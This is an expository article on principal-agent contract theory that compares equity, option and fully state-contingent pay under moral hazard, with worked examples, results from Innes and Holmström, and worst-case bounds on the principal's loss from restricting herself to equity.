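# Equity pay versus fully state-contingent pay: what restricting the form of a contract costs the principal

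## What are equity pay and fully state-contingent pay?

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies agreements between people whose interests differ. In its standard problem, a principal owns a project and collects the revenue, while an agent does the work and bears the cost of his own effort. The principal cannot see how hard the agent works. Effort raises the chance of high revenue but doesn't guarantee it, so low revenue may be due to low effort or bad luck. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Bengt Holmström published an influential formal model of it in 1979, part of the work for which he shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics with Oliver Hart.

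The principal observes revenue, so she can tie pay to it. Equity pay gives the agent the same share of revenue whatever happens. Fully state-contingent pay sets a separate amount for every possible revenue level ("state" is another word for outcome). Equity is a special case of fully state-contingent pay, so the principal can never gain by restricting herself to equity. How much she loses depends on the setting, and economists have studied the loss with theorems and with estimates from actual pay schemes.

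A founder who holds a fifth of a company's stock has equity pay. A manager with stock options gets nothing from them unless the share price ends above a preset strike price, and his gain is then proportional to the excess. A marketing team with a bonus for reaching a sales target gets nothing below the target and a fixed sum at or above it. The bonus is generally neither equity nor an option, so to offer it the principal must be free to choose pay separately for each outcome.

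### The model

The notation follows *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, 2026), which models a team and includes Holmström's single agent as a special case. A project has a finite number of possible outcomes, and outcome $s$ brings the principal revenue $v_s$. The agent's effort $a$ produces performance $Y(a)$, a single number such as the quality of a product. In a team, everyone's effort contributes to the same number. Given performance $Y$, outcome $s$ occurs with probability $P_s(Y)$. The principal sees the outcome but neither $a$ nor $Y$. Before work begins, she commits to a contract that specifies a nonnegative payment $\tau(s)$ for each outcome.

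The agent then chooses his effort to maximise

$$\sum_s P_s(Y(a))\,u(\tau(s)) - C(a),$$

where $u$ is the utility he gets from money and $C$ is his cost of effort, which rises more and more steeply. The principal's expected profit is

$$\sum_s \big(v_s - \tau(s)\big)\,P_s(Y),$$

and she picks the payments that make it largest, knowing how he will respond.

The contract affects effort through one expression. If the agent's best effort is where his marginal gain equals his marginal cost, it satisfies

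$$C'(a) = Y'(a)\sum_s P_s'(Y)\,u(\tau(s)).$$

The sum on the right is his marginal reward for performance. Each $P_s'(Y)$ is the rate at which an outcome becomes more or less likely as performance improves, and these rates add up to zero because the probabilities of all outcomes always add up to one. A flat salary therefore makes the sum zero and induces no effort. The price of incentives is the extra expected payment the principal must make to raise the sum by one unit, and it depends on the form of the contract.

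### The three forms of contract

| Form | Payment in outcome $s$ | What the principal chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | $\theta v_s$ | a share $\theta$ |
| Option | $\theta \max(v_s - K,\, 0)$ | a share $\theta$ and a threshold $K$ |
| Unrestricted | any $\tau(s) \ge 0$ | a payment for every outcome |

An option with a threshold of zero is equity, and both are among the unrestricted contracts, so the principal's best profit never falls as she moves down the table. The best unrestricted contract can pay less when revenue is higher. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) constructs a case with six revenue levels between 1 and 5.2 in which the best contract pays about 3.93 at revenue 5, about 2.04 at 5.1 and nothing at 5.2. A salesperson on that contract could earn more by hiding or cancelling an order.

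Writers use the word "linear" for more than one of the contract forms in the table. In the 2018 paper, a linear contract is a pure share. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2007), in *On the Performance of Linear Contracts*, let the principal add a threshold or a lump sum. In their benchmark case, the best "linear" contract gives the agent nothing for output below 4.09 and 87.9% of the output above that level. Under the table's definitions, this contract is an option. A pure share has no range of low outputs that earn the agent nothing, so a result about one form may not hold for the other.

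### A worked example

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give a small case in which the forms come apart. Revenue can be 0, 1 or 7. The agent has three choices:

- Idling costs him nothing and yields revenue 0 for certain.
- Moderate work costs him 1 and yields 1 or 7 with equal chances, an average of 4.
- Hard work costs him 2 and yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise, an average of 6.

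**First best** means the effort and total surplus that would result if the principal could observe effort and write it into the contract. Surplus is revenue minus the cost of effort. It is 0, 3 and 4 for the three choices, so the first best is hard work. A principal who could observe effort would pay the agent 2 and keep 4.

The principal cannot see the agent's effort, so she pays for results. The best unrestricted contract pays him 3 when revenue is 7 and nothing otherwise. If he works hard, he earns 2.5 on average, or 0.5 after his costs. Moderate work would also leave him 0.5, and by the usual convention he breaks the tie in the principal's favour and works hard. She keeps 3.5 on average. Effort is at its first-best level, but the agent gets a surplus of 0.5 because his effort is hidden.

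Hard work costs the agent 1 more than moderate work and adds 2 to average revenue, so with equity he needs a share of at least one half to prefer it. The principal then keeps half of 6, which is 3. If she instead gives him a one-quarter share and settles for moderate work, she keeps three quarters of 4, which is also 3. Either way, she gets 0.5 less than with fully state-contingent pay. An option that pays the agent half of all revenue above 1 recovers the whole 0.5, because it pays him 3 when revenue is 7 and nothing otherwise. A half share of equity pays him the same amounts plus half of the first unit of revenue, which comes in whether he works moderately or hard.

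**Limited liability** is the rule that payments to the agent cannot be negative. Without it, the principal in the example could sell the project to the agent for a fee just under 4 and let him keep the revenue. He would work hard because every gain and loss would be his, and she would get almost all of the surplus. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the scientific background to that year's prize, calls this a franchise contract. It requires an agent who does not mind risk and has money, because one time in six revenue would be 1 and he would have to cover a loss of nearly 3, besides his effort. Dütting and colleagues note in the 2018 paper that a salesperson does not typically buy the company from its owner. Limited liability also rules out a scheme that James Mirrlees analysed in 1975, in which the principal threatens ruinous penalties for results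 that would be very unlikely if the agent did as she wished. In some situations such threats come close to achieving the first best.

**Risk aversion** means that the agent prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. Suppose his utility is the square root of what he receives, so a sure 100 gives him utility 10. A coin flip between nothing and 400 leaves him equally well off, but it costs the principal 200 on average. Incentives require variable pay, which is expensive when the agent dislikes risk. Even a rich agent would not pay full price for the project if he were risk-averse. The classic models could therefore do without limited liability, because either risk aversion or limited liability is enough to stop the principal from simply selling the project to the agent.

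The **likelihood ratio** of an outcome is $P_s'(Y)/P_s(Y)$, the rate at which its probability changes with performance, divided by that probability. Suppose one outcome occurs 10% of the time and another 50%, and a unit rise in performance adds 2 percentage points to the first probability and 5 to the second. Their likelihood ratios are 0.2 and 0.1. The second probability rises more, but the principal pays five times as often, so a unit of incentive costs twice as much. Dasaratha and colleagues show that the best unrestricted contract pays a risk-neutral agent only where the ratio is highest, but generally spreads a risk-averse agent's payments over several outcomes. When the agent chooses among separate actions instead of a continuous level of effort, the equivalent is to compare an outcome's probability under two actions. In the worked example, working hard instead of moderately multiplies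 the chance of revenue 7 by 5/3 and the chance of revenue 1 by 1/3, and the best contract pays only at 7.

### Why two outcomes are a special case

Suppose that the project can only succeed, with revenue $v$, or fail, with revenue zero. Write $P(Y)$ for the chance of success, and $\tau(1)$ and $\tau(0)$ for the payments after success and failure. The agent's payoff is

$$u(\tau(0)) + P(Y)\,\big[u(\tau(1)) - u(\tau(0))\big] - C(a).$$

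The first term does not depend on what he does, so his effort depends only on the difference in brackets. If the principal cuts the failure payment to zero and lowers the success payment until the difference is what it was before, his effort stays the same and she pays less in both outcomes. For a risk-neutral agent, payments of 10 after failure and 30 after success induce the same effort as payments of 0 and 20, and the second pair saves the principal 10 in either outcome.

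When a project either succeeds and earns revenue $v$ or fails and earns nothing, an optimal contract pays nothing at failure and some amount $\tau(1)$ at success. This is an equity contract, because the agent receives the share $\tau(1)/v$ of revenue in both outcomes. Dasaratha and colleagues conclude that every optimal contract in this setting is equity pay, including for teams and risk-averse agents. The two-outcome model is popular because it is easy to solve, but restricting the principal to equity never costs the principal anything in it.

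One of the two conditions for the equivalence is that the agent has no better offer elsewhere. Bose and colleagues give their agent an outside alternative. When it is attractive enough, the principal has to pay him something even at the lowest output, where revenue is zero and a share of it would pay him nothing.

The other condition is that failure brings in nothing. In a second example from the 2018 paper by Dütting and colleagues, an idle agent yields revenue 1 for certain, and an agent who works, at a cost of 4/3, yields 3 for certain. The principal's best contract pays 4/3 at revenue 3 and leaves her 5/3. With equity, the agent compares a share of 3, less his cost, with the same share of 1, so he works only if the share is at least two thirds. That leaves the principal 1, the same as if she paid nothing. Equity does worse because it gives the agent part of the revenue that would have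 come in anyway. An option that pays him two thirds of revenue above 1 avoids this and gives the same payments as the best contract. So restricting the principal to equity can reduce her profit with only two outcomes when failure brings in revenue, but it takes at least three when failure brings in nothing.

### Two ways to measure the loss

Let $\Pi^*$ be the principal's profit under the best unrestricted contract, $\Pi_E$ her profit under the best equity contract, and $\Pi_0$ her profit if she pays nothing. The loss from equity as a fraction of total profit is

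$$\frac{\Pi^* - \Pi_E}{\Pi^*},$$

and as a fraction of the gain over paying nothing it is

$$\frac{\Pi^* - \Pi_E}{\Pi^* - \Pi_0}.$$

The two fractions have the same numerator, so the second equals the first multiplied by $\Pi^*/(\Pi^* - \Pi_0)$, a factor that is large when the principal would earn most of the profit without any incentive pay. In the example with revenues 1 and 3, equity costs the principal 40% of her profit and all of her gain from incentives.

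The gap can be much wider. Adding 100 to every outcome in the worked example with revenues 0, 1 and 7 is like having the agent join an established company. The best unrestricted contract still pays 3 at the highest revenue and earns the principal 103.5. Even the one-quarter share that induces moderate work would now cost her 26, so her best equity contract pays nothing and earns 100. She loses about 3% of total profit and the entire gain. Without the extra 100, an idle agent produces nothing, so $\Pi_0$ is zero and both fractions equal one seventh. That case resembles a start-up that would be worthless without its founder's work, while the case with the extra 100 is closer to a manager's pay at a large firm.

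Published losses are usually given as a percentage of total profit, so a small percentage may be a large share of the profit that incentive pay is meant to add. Bose and colleagues use total profit, and in their benchmark the principal earns 3.73 with the option and 3.77 with the unrestricted contract, a loss of about 1%. Output in their model averages zero when effort is zero, so the choice of measure makes no difference there. They note that when the principal's profit is close to zero, a trivial absolute loss can look enormous as a percentage, so they only compare contracts in cases where her profit is at least a tenth of the agent's reservation utility, the level he could get elsewhere.

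Other work measures total surplus, which is the sum of the principal's and the agent's shares. Chu and Sappington, in *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, credit William Rogerson with showing that a pair of simple procurement contracts can secure at least three quarters of the surplus that a fully optimal contract can. A share of surplus does not translate directly into a share of profit. In the original worked example, a half share of equity induces hard work and so preserves the first-best surplus of 4, yet it reduces the principal's profit by a seventh.

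## What does a principal give up by paying one agent a fixed share?

A principal who pays a fixed share of revenue sets only one number, so she cannot choose which outcomes to reward. She ends up paying the agent some money at revenue levels that effort does little to make more likely. How much she wastes depends on what it costs to create incentives at each outcome.

### The price of incentives

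Take a risk-neutral agent with limited liability. His marginal reward for performance is

$$M=\sum_s P_s'(Y)\,\tau(s),$$

and the principal's expected payment is $\sum_s P_s(Y)\,\tau(s)$. Suppose she promises one more unit of money in outcome $s$. She pays it only when $s$ occurs, so her expected payment rises by $P_s$, while $M$ rises by $P_s'$. A unit of $M$ bought through outcome $s$ therefore costs $P_s/P_s'$, which is one divided by the likelihood ratio. That is the price of incentives at outcome $s$. Where better performance makes an outcome less likely, the ratio is negative and a payment there weakens the agent's incentives.

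With an unrestricted contract, the principal pays a risk-neutral agent only at the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio, because incentives cost her the least there. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022) also find this payment rule in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*.

Equity makes her buy at every outcome that brings in money. Write $R(Y)$ for expected revenue. A share $\theta$ costs her $\theta R$ and gives the agent a marginal reward of $\theta R'$, so the price of incentives under equity is $R/R'$. Its reciprocal is

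$$\frac{R'}{R}=\sum_s \frac{P_s v_s}{R}\cdot\frac{P_s'}{P_s},$$

an average of the likelihood ratios in which each outcome counts in proportion to the expected revenue it brings. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so equity is never cheaper than the best unrestricted contract. The two prices are equal only if all the outcomes that bring in revenue have the same likelihood ratio. When a project either succeeds or earns nothing, only one outcome brings in revenue, so the condition holds automatically.

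To induce effort $a$, the principal must give the agent a marginal reward of $M=C'(a)/Y'(a)$. Her expected payment is $M$ times the price per unit of marginal reward, and the form of the contract affects her only through that price.

### An example with three outcomes

Suppose revenue can be 0, 10 or 20, performance is simply effort $a$, and effort costs the agent $6a^2$.

| Revenue | Probability | Change per unit of effort | Price of incentives |
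|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.80-0.60a$ | $-0.60$ | none (pay here weakens incentives) |
| 10 | $0.15+0.30a$ | $+0.30$ | $0.500+a$ |
| 20 | $0.05+0.30a$ | $+0.30$ | $0.167+a$ |

Effort raises the chances of earning revenue of 10 and 20 by the same amount. But 10 is three times as likely as 20 when the agent does nothing, so a bonus at 10 pays him more often for revenue he did not cause. The prices rise with $a$ because an agent who works harder collects his bonus more often.

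Expected revenue is $2.5+9a$, so the price under equity is $(2.5+9a)/9$, or about $0.278+a$. This price lies between the prices at 10 and 20. In the first best, the marginal revenue of effort, 9, equals its marginal cost, $12a$, so effort is 0.75 and total surplus is $2.5+6.75-3.375=5.875$.

The agent chooses effort so that $12a=M$. If a contract has the price $k+a$, the principal's profit is

$$2.5+9a-12a\,(k+a),$$

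which is largest at $a=(9-12k)/24$, where it equals $2.5+(9-12k)^2/48$. Putting in the two prices gives the equity and unrestricted rows of the next table. The option pays the agent all revenue above 10, so he gets 10 when revenue is 20 and nothing otherwise.

| Contract | Pay at 10 | Pay at 20 | Effort | Principal's profit | Agent's pay less effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.500 | 0 |
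| Equity, 31.5% share | 3.15 | 6.30 | 0.236 | 3.169 | 1.122 |
| Option on all revenue above 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.250 | 3.500 | 0.875 |
| Unrestricted | 0 | 11.67 | 0.292 | 3.521 | 1.094 |

Equity costs the principal 0.352, which is 10% of the profit she could make with an unrestricted contract. She would earn 2.5 without incentive pay, and incentive pay can add at most 1.021, so with equity she loses 34% of the possible gain. With the option, she loses only 0.6% of the unrestricted profit and 2% of the gain.

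Most of the principal's loss is overpayment. Under the equity contract, the agent gets 48% of his expected pay when revenue is 10, but those payments supply only a third of his incentive. The principal could have induced the same effort of 0.236 with a bonus paid only when revenue is 20, and saved 0.315. She loses the other 0.037 because effort costs her more under equity, so she induces less of it. The agent does slightly better with equity than with the unrestricted contract, although he works less.

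Revenue that comes in regardless of effort makes the loss larger, as in the earlier example with an extra 100 in every outcome. Here an extra 4.25 is enough to eliminate the gain from equity. It raises the price under equity to $0.75+a$, so the first unit of effort costs as much as it earns and the best share is zero. The bonus paid when revenue is 20 (now 24.25) still adds 1.021 to profit.

Even with the unrestricted contract, limited liability keeps the principal's payoff far below 5.875. Without limited liability, she could sell the project to the agent for up to that amount. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, prove that with a risk-neutral agent she can do no better than such a sale, even if she can observe his effort. Limited liability rules out this sale and so costs her 2.354, nearly seven times what she loses by going from the unrestricted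 contract to equity.

### Requiring the principal's payoff to rise with revenue

Under the unrestricted bonus, the principal keeps all 10 when revenue is 10, but only 8.33 when revenue is 20, because she pays the agent 11.67. She is therefore better off with the lower revenue. When revenue is 10, the agent could secretly borrow another 10 and report 20. He would collect 11.67, repay the loan and keep 1.67.

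Robert Innes studied contracts that avoid this problem in 1990. He assumed that principal and agent are both risk-neutral, that the agent has limited liability and that the principal's payoff never falls as revenue rises. He also assumed that higher revenue is always stronger evidence of effort, meaning that the likelihood ratio rises with revenue. Economists call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. Under these assumptions, the best contract gives the agent everything above some threshold $K$ and nothing below it:

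$$\tau(s)=\max(v_s-K,\,0),\qquad v_s-\tau(s)=\min(v_s,\,K).$$

The agent holds a call option on the revenue with a strike price of $K$. The principal holds a debt contract, because she receives the first $K$ of revenue, or all of it if revenue is less than $K$. The agent is in the same position as an entrepreneur who owes a bank $K$ and keeps whatever is left.

In the three-outcome example, Innes's contract is an option that pays the agent all revenue above 10. Revenue rises in two steps, from 0 to 10 and from 10 to 20. If neither side's payoff may fall as revenue rises, the agent must receive between none and all of each step. A unit of pay on the lower step is paid with probability $0.20+0.60a$, the chance that revenue is at least 10, and adds 0.60 to the agent's marginal reward. The principal's expected payment per unit of marginal reward is therefore $0.333+a$ on the lower step, compared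 with $0.167+a$ on the upper step, so she gives him the whole upper step before offering any of the lower one.

Once the principal has fully paid the upper step, effort is 0.25. Paying one more unit on the lower step would raise effort by 0.05 and expected revenue by 0.45. It would cost her 0.35 directly, because revenue reaches 10 with probability 0.35, and another 0.15 because with the extra effort she would make the existing payment of 10 more often. The total cost of 0.50 exceeds the 0.45 gain, so she does not add the unit. Requiring payoffs to rise with revenue costs her 0.021, compared with the 0.352 she loses with equity.

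### When debt, equity or a capped bonus is best

Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, generalise the step argument to revenue that varies continuously. They keep Innes's risk neutrality and limited liability, and require that neither side's payoff fall as revenue rises. The agent's pay can then rise by no more than one unit for each unit of revenue, and cannot fall. Let $G(v,a)$ be the probability that revenue is at most $v$ when effort is $a$, and let $G_a$ be its rate of change with effort. The benefit of paying the agent a little more of the revenue around $v$ is proportional to $-G_a$, the rate at which effort raises the chance of getting past $v$. The cost is proportional to $1-G$, the chance of getting past $v$ at all. Poblete and Spulber call the quotient the critical ratio:

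$$\gamma(v,a)=\frac{-G_a(v,a)}{1-G(v,a)}.$$

It is one divided by the price of a step. In the example, it is $1/(0.333+a)$ on the lower step and $1/(0.167+a)$ on the upper step.

The best contract gives the agent all of each extra unit of revenue where the critical ratio is above some cut-off, and none of it where the ratio is below. Its shape depends on how the ratio changes with revenue:

- If the ratio rises, the agent gets everything above a threshold, so he has an option and the principal has debt.
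- If it falls, he gets everything up to a cap and nothing more. This is a capped bonus, $\min(v,K)$, and the principal holds the option.
- If it is constant, every way of inducing a given effort costs the same, provided the payment at the lowest revenue is the same. Equity is then one of many best contracts.

The proof compares an arbitrary contract with an all-or-nothing contract that gives the agent the same expected payoff at the effort he chose under the original. Because the all-or-nothing contract concentrates pay where the critical ratio is high, the agent gains more from a little extra effort, so he works harder. His payoff does not fall, and the principal gains because she keeps part of the additional revenue.

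The example can produce all three shapes if we change how effort affects the probabilities. In each row of the next table, a unit of effort lowers the probability of revenue 0 by 0.60, and the row shows how that 0.60 is distributed among the other revenues. The starting probabilities and the cost of effort are unchanged. The last three columns show how much each contract adds to the 2.5 that the principal earns without incentives.

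| Added to the chances of 10 and 20 | Best contract when neither payoff may fall | Unrestricted | Best when neither payoff may fall | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.30 | Option above 10 | 1.021 | 1.000 | 0.669 |
| 0.45 and 0.15 | Equity, among others | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 0.60 and 0 | Bonus capped at 1.67 | 0.188 | 0.083 | 0.021 |

In the middle row, effort raises the probabilities of 10 and 20 by the same percentage, as when a salesperson's effort affects whether there is a sale but not its size. The two outcomes then have the same likelihood ratio, and the principal loses nothing by using equity instead of an unrestricted contract.

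In the bottom row, effort has no effect on the chance of 20, and equity does worst because it pays the agent most at that outcome. It adds a ninth as much as the unrestricted contract and a quarter as much as the capped bonus. The unrestricted contract pays 2.5 at revenue 10 and nothing at 20, so the agent would want to hide the larger revenue. The capped bonus removes that temptation by paying the same at both, but this cuts the principal's gain by more than half.

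Poblete and Spulber's condition for debt is weaker than Innes's. Their critical ratio at $v$ is the average likelihood ratio of all outcomes at or above $v$, which can rise with $v$ even if the individual ratios do not. Suppose revenues of 0, 10, 20 and 30 have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the likelihood ratios at 10, 20 and 30 are 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0. The drop at 20 violates the monotone likelihood ratio property, which Innes assumes. But the average ratio is 0.56 for revenue of 10 or more, 0.60 for 20 or more and 1.0 for 30, so debt is still the best contract for the principal to hold.

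To judge which contract shape to expect in practice, Poblete and Spulber treat revenue as the result of both effort and luck. The critical ratio is then the hazard rate of luck multiplied by the amount of luck that a unit of effort can replace. The hazard rate is roughly the chance that luck is only this good, given that it is at least this good. If revenue is effort times luck, effort is worth more when luck is good, so the amount of luck it can replace rises with luck. If luck is also exponentially distributed, the hazard rate is constant, so the critical ratio rises and the principal should hold debt. A capped bonus is best when effort mainly makes up for bad luck. Poblete and Spulber think a rising ratio is the most common case, since many standard distributions and production functions imply it. They conclude that linear contracts, which for them may include a constant payment as well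 as a share, are "rarely actually optimal".

If that is right, it is puzzling that firms sell shares to investors as well as borrowing from them. *Capacity Constraints in Principal-Agent Problems* (2024) offers an answer. When the agent's capacity for effort is limited, the best arrangement gives the investors debt plus a fraction of the equity. The agent then holds an option with a share below one, so he gets nothing until the debt is paid and only part of each extra unit of revenue after that.

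### Risk aversion and curved pay

All of these results depend on the agent being risk-neutral. If he is risk-averse, the principal generally does better by spreading the agent's pay over several outcomes.

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derived the rule that the best contract follows. Suppose the principal is risk-neutral and raises the agent's utility in outcome $s$ by one small unit. This costs her $1/u'(\tau(s))$ whenever $s$ occurs, so the expected cost is $P_s/u'(\tau(s))$. It raises the agent's expected utility by $P_s$, and she values each unit of that at $\lambda$, because it helps persuade him to accept the job. It also raises his marginal reward by $P_s'$, and she values each unit of that at $\mu$. At the best contract the cost equals the benefit. Dividing by $P_s$ gives

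$$\frac{1}{u'(\tau(s))}=\lambda+\mu\,\frac{P_s'(Y)}{P_s(Y)}.$$

The principal pays zero wherever the formula would require a negative payment. Pay now rises gradually with the likelihood ratio instead of going entirely to the outcome where the ratio is highest. If $\mu$ were zero, the agent would be fully insured, with the same pay in every outcome. Holmström proves that $\mu$ is positive, so the principal always gives up some insurance to motivate the agent.

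Holmström's illustration is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine will run. The principal earns one unit of money for each unit of time, and the running time $x$ has an exponential distribution with mean $a$. The repairman's utility from money $w$ is $2\sqrt{w}$, and effort costs him $a^2$. With $\lambda=1/2$, his effort is 1/2 and his pay is

$$\tau(x)=\left(\frac{x}{2}+\frac14\right)^2.$$

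The repairman gets 1/16 if the machine breaks down at once, 1/4 if it runs for the average time of 1/2, and about 1.56 if it runs for 2. His pay rises faster the longer the machine runs. Beyond a running time of 1.5, which the machine reaches about 5% of the time, each extra unit of revenue raises his pay by more than one unit, so the principal would again prefer an earlier breakdown. If she could observe effort, she would pay him a flat 1/4 and he would work twice as hard. Holmström's measure of welfare, which here is the principal's profit plus half the repairman's utility, would then be 3/4 instead of 9/16.

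A pay schedule can curve because of the agent's preferences, because of the way revenue reflects effort, or both. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, work out common combinations of the two. Preferences determine how the agent's wealth varies with the likelihood ratio. If he has logarithmic utility, $1/u'$ equals his wealth, so his wealth is a linear function of the ratio. With square-root utility, as in the repairman's case, wealth is the square of a linear function of the ratio. With utility $-1/W$, where $W$ is wealth, it is the square root of a linear function, so each further rise in the ratio adds less pay.

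The likelihood ratio rises in a straight line with revenue when revenue is normally distributed with a mean equal to the agent's effort, but it may not for other distributions. If the logarithm of revenue is normally distributed, the ratio rises in a straight line with the logarithm, so it rises more and more slowly as revenue grows. For some distributions with more extreme results than the normal, such as Student's t, the ratio rises and then falls back towards zero, because an extremely high result is more likely to reflect luck than effort. The best pay schedule then falls at the highest revenues. Holmström notes that the best schedule can also have two peaks.

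Optimal pay is therefore linear in revenue only if the two sources of curvature are absent or cancel out. The best-known case is logarithmic utility with a likelihood ratio that is linear in revenue. Even then, the agent generally gets an option, because limited liability keeps pay from going below zero. If revenue has a lower limit, linear pay sometimes stays above zero at every revenue level, but it usually includes a constant, so it still isn't equity.

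Azevedo and Wolff prove their results for agents with good enough offers elsewhere. When the agent's alternative is poor, the principal offers a contract that pays nothing until revenue is quite high, and the agent may prefer to make no effort at all. The formula above misses this possibility because it considers only small changes in effort. In their main numerical example, with normally distributed output and logarithmic utility, the best contract is an option whenever the agent's outside wage is positive, but it is visibly curved when that wage is minus $1,000.

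A fixed share also makes it harder for the principal to use evidence other than revenue. Holmström shows that any signal that gives information about effort beyond what revenue reveals can make both parties better off, however noisy it is. For example, if the principal can tell that a machine failed because of a part the repairman doesn't control, the best contract pays him more than if one of his own parts had failed after the same running time. This result assumes that she can adjust pay freely, and Holmström notes that if she considers only a limited class of contracts, such as linear ones, an informative signal may be of no use to her.

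### The three-outcome example with a risk-averse agent

Risk aversion can also make equity look better. In the earlier project, revenue is 0, 10 or 20, and effort adds equally to the chances of 10 and 20. Suppose the agent now has the repairman's utility of $2\sqrt{w}$ and nothing else changes. He has no outside offer, so $\lambda$ is zero, and Holmström's condition makes his pay proportional to the square of the likelihood ratio.

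| Contract | Pay at 10 | Pay at 20 | Effort | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.500 |
| Option on 50% of revenue above 10 | 0 | 5.02 | 0.112 | 3.089 |
| Equity, 14.7% share | 1.47 | 2.94 | 0.146 | 3.256 |
| Unrestricted | 0.94 | 3.97 | 0.148 | 3.275 |

With a risk-averse agent, equity costs the principal only 0.6% of her profit and 2.5% of the gain from incentives, compared with 10% and 34% when the agent is risk-neutral. The first units of money matter most to a risk-averse agent, so a modest payment at 10 is now a cheap way to motivate him. The option above 10 pays nothing at 10, so it does clearly worse than equity.

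An option with a lower threshold would match the unrestricted contract exactly. It would pay 30.3% of revenue above 6.91, or 0.94 at revenue 10 and 3.97 at 20. The match is exact because the unrestricted contract pays in only two outcomes, and an option has two numbers to set, the share and the threshold. With more outcomes, an option would generally only approximate the best schedule.

Equity does well here because the worst outcome brings in no revenue, so the agent's share pays him nothing in that case. If all three revenues are 4.25 higher, the unrestricted contract still adds 0.775 to the principal's profit, but the best equity share falls to 2% and adds only 0.150. By using equity, the principal then loses about four fifths of the gain from incentives, or 8% of total profit.

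## How large can the loss be across all settings?

In the examples so far, equity has cost the principal between nothing and 40% of her profit. Computer scientists have found that the loss has no upper limit across all combinations of actions, costs and revenues. In the more ordinary cases that economists have calculated, an option usually costs the principal a few per cent of her profit, but equity often costs her about half.

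### The agent's payoff as a set of lines

Suppose a risk-neutral agent chooses among $n$ actions. Action $i$ brings in expected revenue $R_i$ and costs him $c_i$, so with an equity share $\theta$ his expected payoff is $\theta R_i-c_i$. Plotted against $\theta$, this is a straight line with intercept $-c_i$ and slope $R_i$. At any share, the agent picks the action whose line is highest, so his payoff follows the top of all the lines, called their upper envelope. Dütting and colleagues use this envelope to work out the worst case for equity.

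In the first worked example, with revenues of 0, 1 and 7, the agent's payoff lines are 0 for idling, $4\theta-1$ for moderate work and $6\theta-2$ for hard work. He switches from idling to moderate work at a share of one quarter, and to hard work at one half. The principal keeps $(1-\theta)R_i$. Her profit jumps from 0 to 3 at one quarter, falls towards 2 as the share approaches one half, jumps back to 3 there and then falls to 0. The best share is always at a point where the agent switches to a new action, because raising the share between switches only transfers money to him.

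The lines depend only on each action's average revenue and cost. Two projects that match on both give the principal the same profit under equity, even if revenue reveals the agent's action in one project and is only weakly related to it in the other. An unrestricted contract can make use of the information that revenue gives about the action.

### Why equity earns at least $1/n$ of the best profit

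Number the actions on the envelope from 1 to $N$, from left to right, and let $\theta_i$ be the share at which the agent switches from action $i-1$ to action $i$. Write $S_i=R_i-c_i$ for the surplus from action $i$. At $\theta_i$ the agent is indifferent between the two actions, so $c_i-c_{i-1}=\theta_i(R_i-R_{i-1})$. The switch therefore raises the surplus by

$$S_i-S_{i-1}=(1-\theta_i)(R_i-R_{i-1})\le(1-\theta_i)R_i .$$

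The right-hand side is the principal's profit when she offers the share $\theta_i$, so it is at most her best equity profit $\Pi_E$. Each switch therefore adds at most $\Pi_E$ to the surplus. The first action costs the agent nothing, so the principal can get its whole surplus by paying him nothing, and that surplus is also at most $\Pi_E$. Adding up these $N$ amounts gives $S_N\le N\,\Pi_E$.

An agent with a 100% share would choose the action with the largest surplus, so $S_N$ is the first-best surplus. No contract can earn the principal more than $S_N$, because she must at least cover the agent's cost. Equity therefore earns her at least $1/N$ of the best unrestricted profit, and $N$ is at most $n$.

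With two actions, the principal loses at most half of the profit she could earn with fully state-contingent pay. The earlier example with revenues of 1 and 3 came close to this limit, with a loss of 40%. If idling brings in nothing, the first action adds no surplus, and equity guarantees her at least $1/(N-1)$ of that profit, where $N$ is the number of actions. She therefore loses nothing by using equity when the agent can only work or idle.

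A limit that depends on the number of actions doesn't help much when the agent can choose any level of effort. Dütting and colleagues also prove a limit based on the range of expected revenue. They sort the actions into bands so that expected revenue less than doubles within each band. The switches within a band add less than $2\,\Pi_E$ to the surplus in total, so the best unrestricted profit is at most $2\,\Pi_E$ times the number of bands. The number of bands grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest expected revenue. Sorting by cost gives a similar limit with 4 in place of 2.

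The actual loss can be far below these limits. In the three-outcome example with a risk-neutral agent, two bands cover the relevant range of expected revenue, so the limit is three quarters of the principal's profit, but she loses 10%.

### A setting that reaches the limit

Dütting and colleagues show that the loss can be this large by constructing a setting in which every share the principal might offer earns her the same small profit. The next table applies their construction to four actions. Each action brings in ten times as much revenue as the one before, with certainty, and its cost is set so that the share that induces it leaves the principal a profit of exactly 1.

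| Action | Revenue | Cost to the agent | Surplus | Share that induces it | Principal's profit from that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 90% | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 99% | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 99.9% | 1 |

Because revenue reveals the action, an unrestricted contract can pay the agent 996.3 when revenue is 1,000 and nothing otherwise. He is willing to take action 4, and the principal keeps the whole surplus of 3.7. Equity can also induce action 4, but the agent then receives 999 and keeps 2.7 of the surplus, which leaves the principal with 73% less profit.

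Each further action would add 0.9 to the unrestricted profit and nothing to the equity profit. If revenue grew by a factor larger than ten at each step, the 0.9 would rise toward 1, so with $n$ actions the ratio of unrestricted profit to equity profit can come as close to $n$ as we like. The loss is large even if revenue only doubles at each step. With eleven actions and revenues from 1 to 1,024, the same construction gives an unrestricted profit of 6 and an equity profit of 1.

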